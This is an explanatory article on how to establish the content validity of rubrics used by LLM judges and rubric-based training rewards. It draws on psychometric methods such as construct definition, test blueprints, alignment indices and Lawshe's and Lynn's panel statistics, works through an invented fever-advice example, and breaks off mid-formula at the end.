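# Content validity of the rubrics used by LLM judges

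## What an LLM judge's rubric does, and what content validity means

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of AI systems. Developers use one when no program can check an output, for example to assess whether a chatbot gave a worried parent good advice. Someone writes a rubric, a set of criteria that a good output should meet, usually with points for each, and the judge assesses which criteria the output meets. The resulting score, pass or fail, or ranking is the judge's verdict.

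Rubrics came to AI from education, where teachers use them to grade essays and projects. Psychometrics, the science of measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or anxiety, treats a rubric as a measuring instrument. An instrument has content validity if it covers what it should, and psychometricians have spent decades working out how to test for this. Content validity matters for LLM judges because a judge can apply a rubric flawlessly and still measure the wrong thing.

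Benchmarks use rubrics to compare models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, an automated generator turns physicians' responses into criteria, and a model then judges whether the answer being tested meets each one. Companies also use rubrics to assess their own products. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes rubrics that physicians write to assess qualities such as whether a health answer is accurate and whether it directs people to care when they need it. More than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, so a gap in those rubrics could matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM judges. Descript's product team sets the criteria, and people recalibrate the judges from time to time.

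Rubrics also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earned a high reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper on a large Chinese model, drops conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Those reward models reduce each output to a single number. The paper instead uses rubric-guided training data and has the model under training act as its own judge. A gap in a benchmark's rubric misstates how good a model is, but a gap in a training rubric probably does more harm, because training then strengthens answers that skip the missing item just as much as answers that include it.

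### From criteria to a score

The judge receives the user's prompt, the response and the criteria, and returns a decision on each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of judging, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call so that a good impression on one does not influence the decision on the next. The judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and cites its evidence in a sentence or two. Some rubrics divide quality less finely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which make every criterion a yes-or-no proposition.

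For yes-or-no criteria, *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, gives the scoring formula in its plainest form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j* in points, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of the available points that the response earned. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a training reward as the same weighted sum, without the division.

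A rubric can give partial credit by letting *c<sub>j</sub>* take values between 0 and 1. It can also use negative weights to subtract points when a response does something the rubric's author wants to discourage. When a rubric has negative weights, Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the sum of the positive weights alone and then clip the score to the range 0 to 1. *LiveMedBench* does the same.

In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot that a two-year-old has a fever and asks what to do. The rubric has five criteria worth ten points. One answer is tidy and warm but never mentions the signs that call for urgent care. Another gives all the medical content in a single blunt paragraph.

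| Criterion | Points | Tidy answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives safe dosing for fever medicine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises fluids | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses clear headings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has a kind tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The tidy answer scores (0 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 10, or 0.7, although it omits what the parent may most need to know. The blunt answer also scores 0.7, although few paediatricians would hesitate to choose between the two. The judge made no mistake in scoring either answer. The formula is compensatory, meaning that points for headings and kindness make up for points lost on urgent signs. It is also closed, so nothing outside the list can change the score.

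### The construct, and two ways to miss it

A construct is the quality that the rubric's author wants to measure. Suppose the fever rubric's construct is the safety of the advice, meaning whether a parent who followed it would keep the child out of danger. Content validity is the degree to which the criteria are relevant to that construct and represent all of it in proportion.

Each criterion can be checked for relevance on its own. Safe dosing is relevant because a wrong dose can injure a child, while clear headings are barely relevant, if at all. Representativeness depends on the whole set of criteria, so reading them one at a time won't reveal it. The fever rubric gives three points to urgent signs and three to headings and tone together, which is odd for a measure of safety. It also has no criterion for asking the parent about missing facts, such as how long the fever has lasted or whether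 the child has another illness. Physicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI counted failure to seek needed context as a fault. To judge whether a rubric's proportions are right, someone has to write down the parts of the construct and the share each deserves. Test developers call this plan a blueprint.

The psychologist Samuel Messick wrote the standard description of both failures. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he describes construct underrepresentation, in which an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. The missing criterion about context is an example. The underrepresentation would be worse if the rubric's author also removed the criterion on urgent signs. Seven points would remain and the tidy answer would earn all of them, so its score would rise from 0.7 to 1.0 with no change to the answer. In *AI Measurement Science*,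 Truong and Koyejo (2025) give the example of an AI benchmark that is called a "reasoning" test but whose questions require only factual recall.

Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores differ because of something other than the construct. Two fever answers with identical medical content will differ by 0.2 if only one has headings. Messick divides this fault into irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty, and the headings criterion produces both. An unsafe answer can easily gain two points by using headings, while a voice assistant loses two points even when its advice is sound, because spoken answers have no headings. Messick held that construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance operate in all assessments, so the useful question is how much of each a rubric has.

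Whether headings are irrelevant depends on the construct, though, so an author who hasn't stated the construct can't settle the question. Messick is more cautious here than people who cite the two threats tend to be. He notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". The same applies to the fever rubric. If its author wanted to measure how well an answer serves a frightened parent, headings would help that parent find the dose, and kindness might keep them reading. Two points for headings might still be too many, but the criterion would be relevant.

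Messick treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the instrument. A score of 7 out of 10 describes how an answer did on the invented rubric, and taking it to mean that the answer is fairly safe is a poor interpretation. In Messick's unified theory, content relevance and representativeness are one aspect of construct validity, to be weighed with other evidence about what a score means. Psychometricians still dispute whether content validity should count as validity.

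### Reliability, appearance and outside standards

Several other properties of a rubric are easy to confuse with content validity, and developers often report them instead. The most common is reliability, which is whether the same output gets the same verdict from another judge, or from the same judge on another day. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adapts psychometric checks to AI rubrics and describes reliable evaluations as "necessary but not sufficient" for valid interpretation. For example, almost any two judges will agree on whether an answer meets the headings criterion, but their agreement provides no information about the child.

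Making a rubric more reliable can make it less relevant. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the reports of AI research tools against 931 criteria designed by experienced researchers. The models disagreed on 27.9% of decisions about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. An author who cut criteria to raise agreement would tend to remove the ones that call for judgment, which in many fields are the ones an expert would most want to keep.

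Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how much steadiness and validity can differ. They reasoned that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone and change it when a small edit alters the construct. In the fever example, rewording a heading should not change the verdict, but multiplying the dose by ten should. Judges with an average invariance of 0.945 under harmless edits scored only 0.319 on sensitivity to edits that mattered, a large gap that reporting only their consistency would have hidden.

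*A scoping review of measures to assess health professionals' competencies* defines face validity as how well a measure appears, on the surface, to measure what it claims to. The fever rubric has high face validity, since all five lines look sensible and a busy product manager would probably approve them. Missing criteria rarely make a list look worse, because readers tend to check the lines that are there.

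Another kind of evidence comes from comparing scores with an outside standard. Psychometricians call this criterion validity, where "criterion" means the outside standard, not a line in a rubric. For the fever rubric, the standard might be paediatricians' overall ratings of the same answers or, much better but much harder to get, what happened to the children. Often no such standard exists. *Evaluation of measurement properties of self-administered PROMs*, a review of questionnaires for patients with shoulder pain, sets criterion validity aside because such questionnaires have no "gold standard" to match.

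Where a standard does exist, agreement with it is useful, but it can mislead in two ways. If nearly every answer in the test set lists the urgent signs, scores from a rubric without that criterion would closely match the paediatricians' ratings until a new model omitted those signs. The standard may also share the rubric's faults. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the surface form of responses could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could agree with those voters quite often by relying on the same surface features.

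### Whether the rubric is right, and whether the judge is

When a verdict is wrong, the fault may lie in the rubric or in the judge, and the remedies differ. Suppose an answer tells the parent to call a doctor at once if the child is hard to wake or struggling to breathe, but the judge marks the urgent-signs criterion unmet. The rubric has the right criterion, and the judge misapplied it. A stronger model, clearer wording, or a vote among several judges might fix that. If the rubric has no such criterion, a stronger model will return the same wrong score more consistently.

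*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working as a team. The researchers wanted to measure asserted falsehood, meaning untrue things that an agent presents as fact. Their judge counted any incompatible statement, so an agent that reported a teammate's error could be blamed for it. Three capable judges reproduced the fault when their labels went through the original scoring. The mismatch was also correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of merely adding noise. Because a better judge would not have fixed the problem, the researchers had to change the question.

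Researchers can tell the two faults apart by keeping either the rubric or the judge fixed and varying the other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of research tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's tool an average score of 0.620 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.771. Both used the same rubrics, so the difference came from the judges. Both models ranked the three tools in the same order, but that agreement isn't evidence that the 931 criteria were the right ones. Aich and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research, which rated rubrics by how well judges agreed or by how much models improved after training on them. Those results depend on both the rubric and the model that applies it, and they can be excellent even when a clear, consistent rubric measures the wrong thing.

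Anthropic sensibly advises developers to calibrate model graders against human experts, but these checks need the same care, because the result depends on what the experts are given. A paediatrician who fills in the fever rubric line by line will give the tidy answer seven points, as the judge did, and the check will show perfect agreement. A paediatrician who sees only the parent's question and the answer is much more likely to object that the answer doesn't say when to go to hospital.

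## Defining what the rubric should cover

Nobody can judge what a rubric leaves out until someone has written down what it should cover. The paediatrician's objection, for example, is a valid criticism of the rubric only if its author meant to measure safety.

Fitzpatrick (1983), in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, describes an algebra test that represents textbook problems on linear algebra and logarithms well, but not those on trigonometry. A teacher can reasonably read the scores as skill in the topics the test covers, but has weaker grounds for reading them as skill in elementary algebra as a whole. Fitzpatrick separates checking the items against the test's written definition from checking that definition against what the test's user wants to know. A rubric can pass one check and fail the other. If a hospital borrows a pharmacist's rubric for advice on fever medicine, every criterion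 may fit the pharmacist's definition, but that definition may leave out whether to bring a feverish child to the hospital.

Kreitchmann, Nájera and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Content Validity Assessment With Item Response Theory Modeling*, list four aspects of content evidence, which they take from the psychometrician Stephen Sireci. The first step is to define the domain, before the test exists. The other aspects concern the test itself: how well it represents the domain, how relevant it is, and how carefully its developers built it. Experts who rate items also need detailed definitions from the blueprint, or each will rate against their own idea of the construct.

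To decide what a rubric should cover, its author defines the construct, divides it into parts, sets each part's share of the score, and specifies the intended use and the population of prompts. These steps affect each other, so authors usually have to revisit earlier ones.

### From a broad idea to a definition

Political scientists have long had to measure things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels that lead from an idea to a number. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the specific meaning a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and the scores are the last level. For an LLM judge, the background concept might be everything people mean by "safe advice". The systematized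 concept is the rubric writer's definition, including its parts. The rubric and the judge's instructions are the indicators, and the verdicts are the scores.

Adcock and Collier imagine someone questioning whether Mexico before 2000, when one party had long dominated, should score 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. The objection could be that the index fails to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Adcock and Collier treat only the first as a question of measurement validity. Someone who calls a fever rubric "wrong" could likewise mean either thing, and adding criteria won't satisfy a critic who rejects the definition.

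Once a concept is defined, the next step is to check whether the indicator omits anything important or includes anything that doesn't belong. Adcock and Collier give an example of each. Pamela Paxton found that several prominent scholars had included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but counted only men's suffrage in their measures. Her case was clear because their written definitions specified universal suffrage, and the findings changed substantially when she included women's suffrage. Tatu Vanhanen's index used the percentage of votes won by parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measured the structure of the party system.

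A one-sentence definition is rarely enough. Two authors could easily write quite different rubrics from "advice that keeps the child out of danger". Adcock and Collier want an account of the concept's parts and of how it differs from similar concepts. Kenneth Bollen, for example, divided political democracy into political rights and political liberties, and distinguished it from stability and from social or economic democracy.

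In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt the four levels to generative AI and argue that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define stereotypes broadly and leave crowdworkers to fill in the rest. If the workers disagree about whether a true generalization about a social group is a stereotype, the benchmark's scores combine judgments based on different definitions.

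One example is measuring text that demeans social groups. The researcher first chooses the groups to consider and a definition of demeaning text, then identifies patterns a reader could observe, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes a variable that counts how often it occurs in an output, and the sum of these counts gives the extent of demeaning text. These steps specify what to measure, and they come before choosing annotators, writing their guidelines and building the scoring procedure.

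### Dividing the construct and setting the shares

*Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (1995), by Stephen Haynes, David Richard and Edward Kubany, gives clinical psychologists a procedure for dividing a construct into facets. A questionnaire writer first specifies what the construct includes and excludes, then lists its facets. For anxiety, these might be worry, bodily symptoms and avoidance. The facets can come from theory, earlier instruments, experts or interviews with patients. The writer then matches items to facets in a table, so that each facet has items in proportion to its importance. The procedure sets no numerical threshold for adequate coverage. Haynes and colleagues also say that content validity depends on purpose, since a questionnaire that works for quick screening may cover too little for planning treatment.

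Teachers have a simpler method of setting proportions, called a table of specifications or test blueprint. *Classroom Test Construction* (Fives and DiDonato-Barnes, 2013) illustrates it with a fifth-grade history unit that has 12 objectives, 150 minutes of teaching and a ten-item test. An objective that took 15 minutes had 10% of the class time, so it gets 10% of the test, or one item. Further columns record whether each item calls for recall or for higher-level thinking such as analysis. The only threshold is proportionality, and rounding to whole items makes it approximate. For example, the objective on Benjamin Franklin's contributions to Philadelphia took five minutes, which comes to 0.33 of an item, so the test omits it.

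The column for levels of thinking would be useful in a rubric too. Listing the signs of dehydration shows recall, but applying them to a child who hasn't had a wet nappy since morning is harder. A criterion that only requires an answer to mention dehydration can't distinguish between the two.

Class time doesn't show what a parent needs, though, and dropping small topics through rounding would be reckless in a safety rubric, where the rarest sign may be the deadliest. Licensing exams are a closer model because they are also meant to protect the public. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, explain that developers of these exams first state the exam's purpose clearly, then identify what practice requires at the relevant level, such as entry to the profession. They usually do this through a job analysis, also called a practice analysis, in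 which analysts list the tasks of the job and survey practitioners about how often they do each one and how important it is. A rare task can then make up a large share of the exam if mistakes in it are dangerous.

The result is a set of percentages or ranges that every version of the exam must follow. NCSBN, the council of nursing regulators that owns the US nursing licence exam (NCLEX), drew on practice analyses from 2024, the judgment of an expert panel and feedback from regulators for the 2026 version. In the exam for registered nurses, the Management of Care category keeps its share of 15% to 21%, according to the test-preparation company ATI (2026). Smaller programmes can use a simpler process. In a job aid from the US Department of Defense, the weights come from importance ratings by 5 to 10 experts, who first review the blueprint together so that they understand its content in the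 same way.

An AI developer could collect real questions from parents and ask clinicians how much harm a bad answer to each would cause. Copying the blueprint of a paediatrics exam would be quicker but probably a mistake, because a chatbot's job is different from a paediatrician's. It can't examine the child, so much of its work is finding out what the parent can see and deciding whether someone else should look.

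### A blueprint for the fever rubric

Suppose the fever rubric's author now writes down its construct, which is how well an answer helps a parent keep a feverish child safe at home or get the child to care in time. The intended use is to compare chatbots before a release, and the population is questions from parents of otherwise healthy children aged one to five. The age limit matters because a fever in a baby under three months needs prompt medical assessment, and a rubric that rewards home treatment would be dangerous for those babies.

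The author consults some paediatricians and parents and settles on four parts. The shares are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | What belongs in it | Blueprint share | Existing criteria | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | Signs that need urgent care; questions about missing facts that bear on urgency | 40% | Urgent signs | 3 |
| Safe treatment | Doses, their spacing, medicines to avoid, fluids | 30% | Safe dosing; fluids | 4 |
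| Practical use by the family | Steps the parent can carry out with what is at home; whom to call at night; when to check the child again | 20% | None | 0 |
| Presentation | Clear order, plain words, tone | 10% | Headings; kind tone | 3 |

The rubric has no item for whether the family can use the answer in practice. An answer that gives the correct dose in milligrams per kilogram would earn all three points for dosing, even if the parent has no scales and a bottle marked in millilitres. Presentation has three times its planned share of the rubric.

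Even without new criteria, rescaling the existing ones to the blueprint's planned shares would break the tie between the two answers in the original example. The tidy answer would score 30 for treatment and 10 for presentation, or 40 out of 100. The blunt answer would score 40 for urgent care and 30 for treatment, or 70. Neither can earn the 20 points for practical use until someone writes criteria for it.

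The missing criterion about context is harder to spot in the table because the urgent-care row already has one criterion and looks covered. Dividing that part more finely would make the omission obvious but lengthen the rubric, and Adcock and Collier warn that complete indicators can become slow and costly to use. Two well-divided parts might be enough to screen out dangerous answers, but someone choosing a chatbot for families probably needs all four.

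### Comparing a test with a curriculum

Schools often start with a curriculum that someone else has written and need to know whether a test matches it. Education researchers check this with alignment studies. In the method that Norman Webb developed from 1997, reviewers assign each test item to a curriculum objective and rate how much thinking the item and the objective each demand. The curriculum groups its objectives under broader standards, and the reviewers then apply four criteria to each standard.

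| Webb's criterion | What reviewers check | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Number of items on the standard | At least 6 |
| Depth of knowledge | Share of items at least as demanding as their objectives | At least 50% |
| Range of knowledge | Share of the standard's objectives with at least one item | At least 50% |
| Balance of representation | How evenly the items fall across the objectives they test | At least 0.7 on an index that reaches 1 |

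The method scores each criterion separately for each standard, so a test can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Balance, for example, counts only the objectives that have items. A test with two items on each of three objectives gets a perfect 1 for balance even if the standard has ten objectives, and only the range criterion would show that the other seven have no items.

Webb's questions apply to rubrics better than the thresholds do. The minimum of six items comes from an estimate of how many a school test needs for a reasonably dependable score on one standard. The five-line fever rubric would fall short of that minimum in every part, which isn't very informative. The 50% rule for range is too lenient for urgent care, since a rubric could omit half of the danger signs and still pass.

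Andrew Porter's method, from *Measuring the Content of Instruction* (2002), produces a single number. Reviewers lay out a grid of topics by level of thinking and record the share of the curriculum and the share of the test in each cell. The index is

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |x_i - y_i|}{2}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the two shares for cell *i*. It is 1 when the shares match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap at all. If a curriculum is half arithmetic and half geometry but the test is 80% arithmetic and 20% geometry, the differences are 0.3 and 0.3, so alignment is 0.7. Porter's index has no fixed pass mark, and researchers mostly use it to compare one test or classroom with another. The same calculation can compare a rubric with its blueprint.

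The index counts a missing percentage point of geometry the same as a missing point of arithmetic. That may be fair in a classroom, but a gap in a rubric's coverage of urgent care is much worse than an equal gap in its coverage of presentation. Both methods also take the curriculum as given, so a test can align perfectly with a bad curriculum.

### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

A single rubric for all fever questions needs only a blueprint of the domain and a rule for criteria that don't apply to a given question. If a parent asks how to store the medicine, it makes little sense to deduct 40 points from the answer for omitting danger signs.

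Many benchmarks instead have a separate rubric for each prompt, as *LiveMedBench* does. Each criterion can then suit its prompt, but the benchmark's overall coverage depends on its mix of prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 100 fever prompts, each with an excellent rubric. In 10 of them, the child may need hospital care, and those rubrics give urgent care 80% of the points. The other 90 describe mild fevers, and their rubrics give it 20%. Across the benchmark, urgent care gets 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26% of the score. Reaching the planned 40% would require about a third of the prompts to involve a child who may need hospital care.

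A benchmark with one rubric per prompt therefore needs a plan for sampling prompts as well as a blueprint. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template for stating a measurement task: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Amount, concept, instances and population each need their own definition. Suppose developers want to know how often a search chatbot stereotypes people in ordinary use. If they test it with prompts from red teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, they will vastly overestimate the problem, even if the concept and the scoring are sound.

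The right population depends on the purpose. Wallach and colleagues would sample typical use to learn what ordinary users are likely to encounter, and adversarial use to help developers build safeguards. In the fever benchmark, making a third of the prompts possible emergencies gives urgent care a weight that suits its consequences, but the average score no longer reflects performance on a normal week of questions. Reporting separate scores for emergency and mild cases avoids having to choose between the two aims.

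A product that hasn't launched has no record of typical use. Wallach and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on replaying questions from an older chatbot, because what users type next depends on the system's last response. Simulated users are a common substitute, but someone has to check that they behave like real ones.

Writing a blueprint by hand for each of several thousand prompts takes a lot of work, so some researchers automate it. Aich and colleagues had a language model read each task's instruction and sort content into five levels, from core to irrelevant. For an audit of emergency heart care, the model placed the timing of heart tracings in the core level and the structure of the report only in the general level. This method takes little effort, but the model sees only the instruction. If nothing in a parent's question suggests that the family has no scales at home,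 both the blueprint and the rubric could easily omit the need for an answer that works without them.

### Who takes part, and what happens when they disagree

Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the definition from the instrument lets people such as users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities join the debate about what to measure. A parent, for example, may have no view on how to prompt an LLM judge but can explain what makes a dose hard to measure at three in the morning. If nobody writes the definition down, the choices behind it appear only in scoring rules and code that few people in these groups can read. A rubric in plain English is easier to understand than most instruments, but readers still have to infer from its criteria what the author decided to leave out.

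For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants first helped define what makes an image of an object such as a guide cane appropriate, and the researchers then explored how a model could apply the resulting rubrics. In most evaluations, people like these join at the end, to rate outputs.

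They can also check a definition that others have drafted. In Wallach and colleagues' example of demeaning text, members of the affected groups might notice that the definition omits a pattern, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". But people who are first consulted at that stage may still feel excluded, and by then the main choices are harder to undo.

Consulting more people often reveals disagreement about what "helpfulness" means. A parent may want a short answer and some reassurance, while a paediatrician may think a list of questions is most helpful, and a product manager may care whether the parent comes back. A blueprint arguably doesn't resolve this dispute. Whoever writes it chooses one view of helpfulness, and the percentages then make that choice look like a technical finding.

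Adcock and Collier accept that researchers have a real but limited choice of definition, because one too far from ordinary meanings will mislead or confuse people. They advise researchers to justify their choice by the purpose of the study, rather than claim that the word itself rules out the alternatives. For instance, someone studying whether democracy leads to economic equality has to keep equality out of the definition of democracy. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a kind tone makes parents more likely to follow safety advice should keep tone out of the safety score.

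They also place disputes about the background concept outside measurement validity, whereas Wallach and colleagues make contestedness one facet of content validity. Wallach and colleagues' approach seems safer for rubrics. A parent who disagrees with a fever rubric usually can't publish a rival one, the way a political scientist can publish a rival index of democracy, so the developer's validity check may be the only time anyone raises the objection.

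A rubric without a blueprint still gives some qualities more weight than others, which is the best reply to the objection that developers who write a blueprint are deciding by decree what matters. The original fever rubric gave 30% of its points to headings and tone, and nobody had to defend that figure because nobody had stated it as a decision. A blueprint shows the figure, so a parent or paediatrician can dispute it. This advantage is modest, because a developer who publishes a blueprint doesn't have to change it in response to objections.

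Where the disagreement is deep, the developer can write more than one blueprint and score the answers under each. Suppose a product team defines helpfulness mainly as ease of reading and gives presentation 50%, safe treatment 20%, and urgent care and practical use 15% each. When the existing criteria are rescaled to those weights, the tidy answer earns 70 and the blunt answer 35, the reverse of their order under the paediatricians' blueprint. A buyer comparing chatbots has to decide which definition of helpfulness to use only if the blueprints rank the chatbots differently.

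## Panel ratings of single criteria

Once a rubric's author has a blueprint, they can ask subject experts whether each criterion belongs. Psychometricians call this a panel study. The experts rate each criterion separately, and the author uses the ratings to decide whether to keep, revise or drop it. The standard methods date from the 1970s and 1980s and need little more than a questionnaire and some arithmetic.

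Suppose the fever rubric's author recruits ten people: three emergency doctors, three general paediatricians, two nurses from a telephone advice line and two parents. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) recommends at least ten experts who know the subject thoroughly and are trained in the task. Many panels are smaller. Each member of the fever panel receives the blueprint's definition of the construct, the five criteria and a space for comments. The author leaves out the points so that nobody infers that urgent signs must matter because they carry three points.

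Raters need careful instructions. When Kreitchmann and colleagues collected ratings for a personality questionnaire, they gave raters practice examples about an unrelated trait, repeated the construct's definition on every page, and told raters to ignore whether an item was worded positively or negatively. The last instruction would suit rubrics with negative weights. For example, a criterion that deducts points for recommending aspirin is highly relevant to a child's safety, even though a good answer never meets it.

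Panel members should also rate alone, because the statistics assume that the ratings are independent. In a meeting, one confident member can easily sway the rest.

### Votes for "essential"

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe published the content validity ratio (CVR) in 1975 for tests that employers used in hiring. As Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, recount, US civil rights laws and court cases had put pressure on employers to show that their tests matched the job. Each panel member calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary", and the ratio is

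$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number of members who vote "essential" and *N* is the size of the panel. The CVR is 1 if everyone votes "essential", 0 if exactly half do and -1 if nobody does. The fever panel votes like this:

| Criterion | "Essential" votes out of 10 | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 10 | 1.0 |
| Gives safe dosing for fever medicine | 9 | 0.8 |
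| Advises fluids | 8 | 0.6 |
| Uses clear headings | 3 | -0.4 |
| Has a kind tone | 4 | -0.2 |

Headings and tone have negative CVRs because most of the panel considers them inessential. Some criteria would get a positive CVR even if the members voted at random, so Lawshe set the cut-off for keeping a criterion at a number of votes that chance would rarely produce.

To find it, imagine that each of the ten members tosses a coin to decide between "essential" and anything else. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equally likely patterns of votes. One pattern has ten "essential" votes, ten patterns have nine, and 45 have eight. So

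$$P(9 \text{ or more}) = \frac{10 + 1}{1024} = 0.011 \qquad P(8 \text{ or more}) = \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{1024} = 0.055$$

Lawshe accepted a 5% risk of keeping an item by chance. With eight votes the risk is slightly higher than that, so a criterion needs nine. The criteria on urgent signs and dosing pass, but the one on fluids does not.

Using a coin flip to model chance is debatable, because a member who picked at random from Lawshe's three options would say "essential" a third of the time, not half. Wilson and colleagues note this and explain that Lawshe treated the two lower options as one. If the chance is a third, seven votes are enough (the probability of getting at least seven by chance is 0.020), and the fluids criterion passes comfortably.

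Lawshe's table of cut-offs is also disputed. His colleague Lowell Schipper calculated it, and neither man recorded how. The required CVR mostly falls as panels grow, but it rises from 0.75 with eight raters to 0.78 with nine, which looked like a mistake. Wilson and colleagues recalculated the table using the normal distribution, a smooth curve that approximates the binomial probabilities above. They also concluded that Schipper had used a two-tailed test, which is stricter than the one named in Lawshe's label. Their cut-off for ten raters is 0.52, so a criterion with eight votes, a CVR of 0.6, would pass.

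Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, traced the difference to errors in Wilson and colleagues' recalculation. Wilson and colleagues had left out the continuity correction, which adjusts for approximating whole-number vote counts with a smooth curve, and had misread a spreadsheet function that returns one vote fewer than the number needed. With the correction, Ayre and Scally reproduced Schipper's cut-offs for panels of ten or more, apart from a difference of 0.01 at thirteen. They also found no anomaly at nine raters, because seven votes out of eight give a CVR of 0.75, eight out of nine give 0.78, and no value in between is possible. They advise against using the 2012 table. Their exact probabilities are the better choice now that any computer can calculate them.

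| Panel size | "Essential" votes needed | Lowest CVR that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 |

A panel of five to seven must be unanimous for a criterion to pass, so one careless member can remove a good criterion. With 40 members, a criterion can pass even if 14 of them consider it inessential. Passing shows only that a criterion got more votes than chance would predict, and even this is weak evidence when the rubric is long. If ten people voted by coin toss on the 931 criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of research tools, about ten criteria would get at least nine votes.

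The cut-off also reflects the needs of employers. Wilson and colleagues consider it safer to err on the strict side in hiring, because this protects an employer from the allegation that a test includes things the job doesn't require. In a safety rubric, dropping a necessary criterion is probably worse than keeping an unnecessary one. An unnecessary criterion on fluids distorts the score by a point, but if a necessary one is dropped, an answer that never mentions fluids loses nothing. The fever rubric's author could reasonably keep a criterion with eight votes, or read the two dissenters' comments before deciding. If both wanted the criterion to cover signs of dehydration, the author can revise it and ask the panel to rate it again.

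### Ratings of relevance

Nurse researchers more often use the content validity index (CVI), which is based on whether panel members consider an item relevant, a lower bar than essential. Members usually rate relevance from 1 to 4, and the item CVI is the share who choose 3 or 4, the ratings that count as relevant. Mary Lynn set out the usual rules in 1986. They require every member to rate the item relevant in panels of five or fewer and allow some dissent in larger ones.

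Suppose the fever panel also rates relevance. The last column gives another index, Aiken's V, which uses the full ratings.

| Criterion | Members giving 4 / 3 / 2 / 1 | Item CVI | Aiken's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent signs | 10 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Safe dosing | 9 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Fluids | 6 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Headings | 3 / 4 / 3 / 0 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Kind tone | 6 / 1 / 0 / 3 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

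Denise Polit, Cheryl Beck and Steven Owen, in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), suggest that an item CVI of at least 0.78 is good evidence of content validity when three or more experts rate the item. By this standard, the criterion on fluids now passes, while those on headings and tone still fail. The result for fluids changed because nine members think the advice is relevant to a feverish child's safety, including one who doesn't think an answer is inadequate without it.

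Polit, Beck and Owen saw a weakness in the CVI: it makes no allowance for agreement by chance. Their remedy is a modified kappa:

$$k^* = \frac{\text{I-CVI} - p_c}{1 - p_c} \qquad p_c = \binom{N}{A} 0.5^N$$

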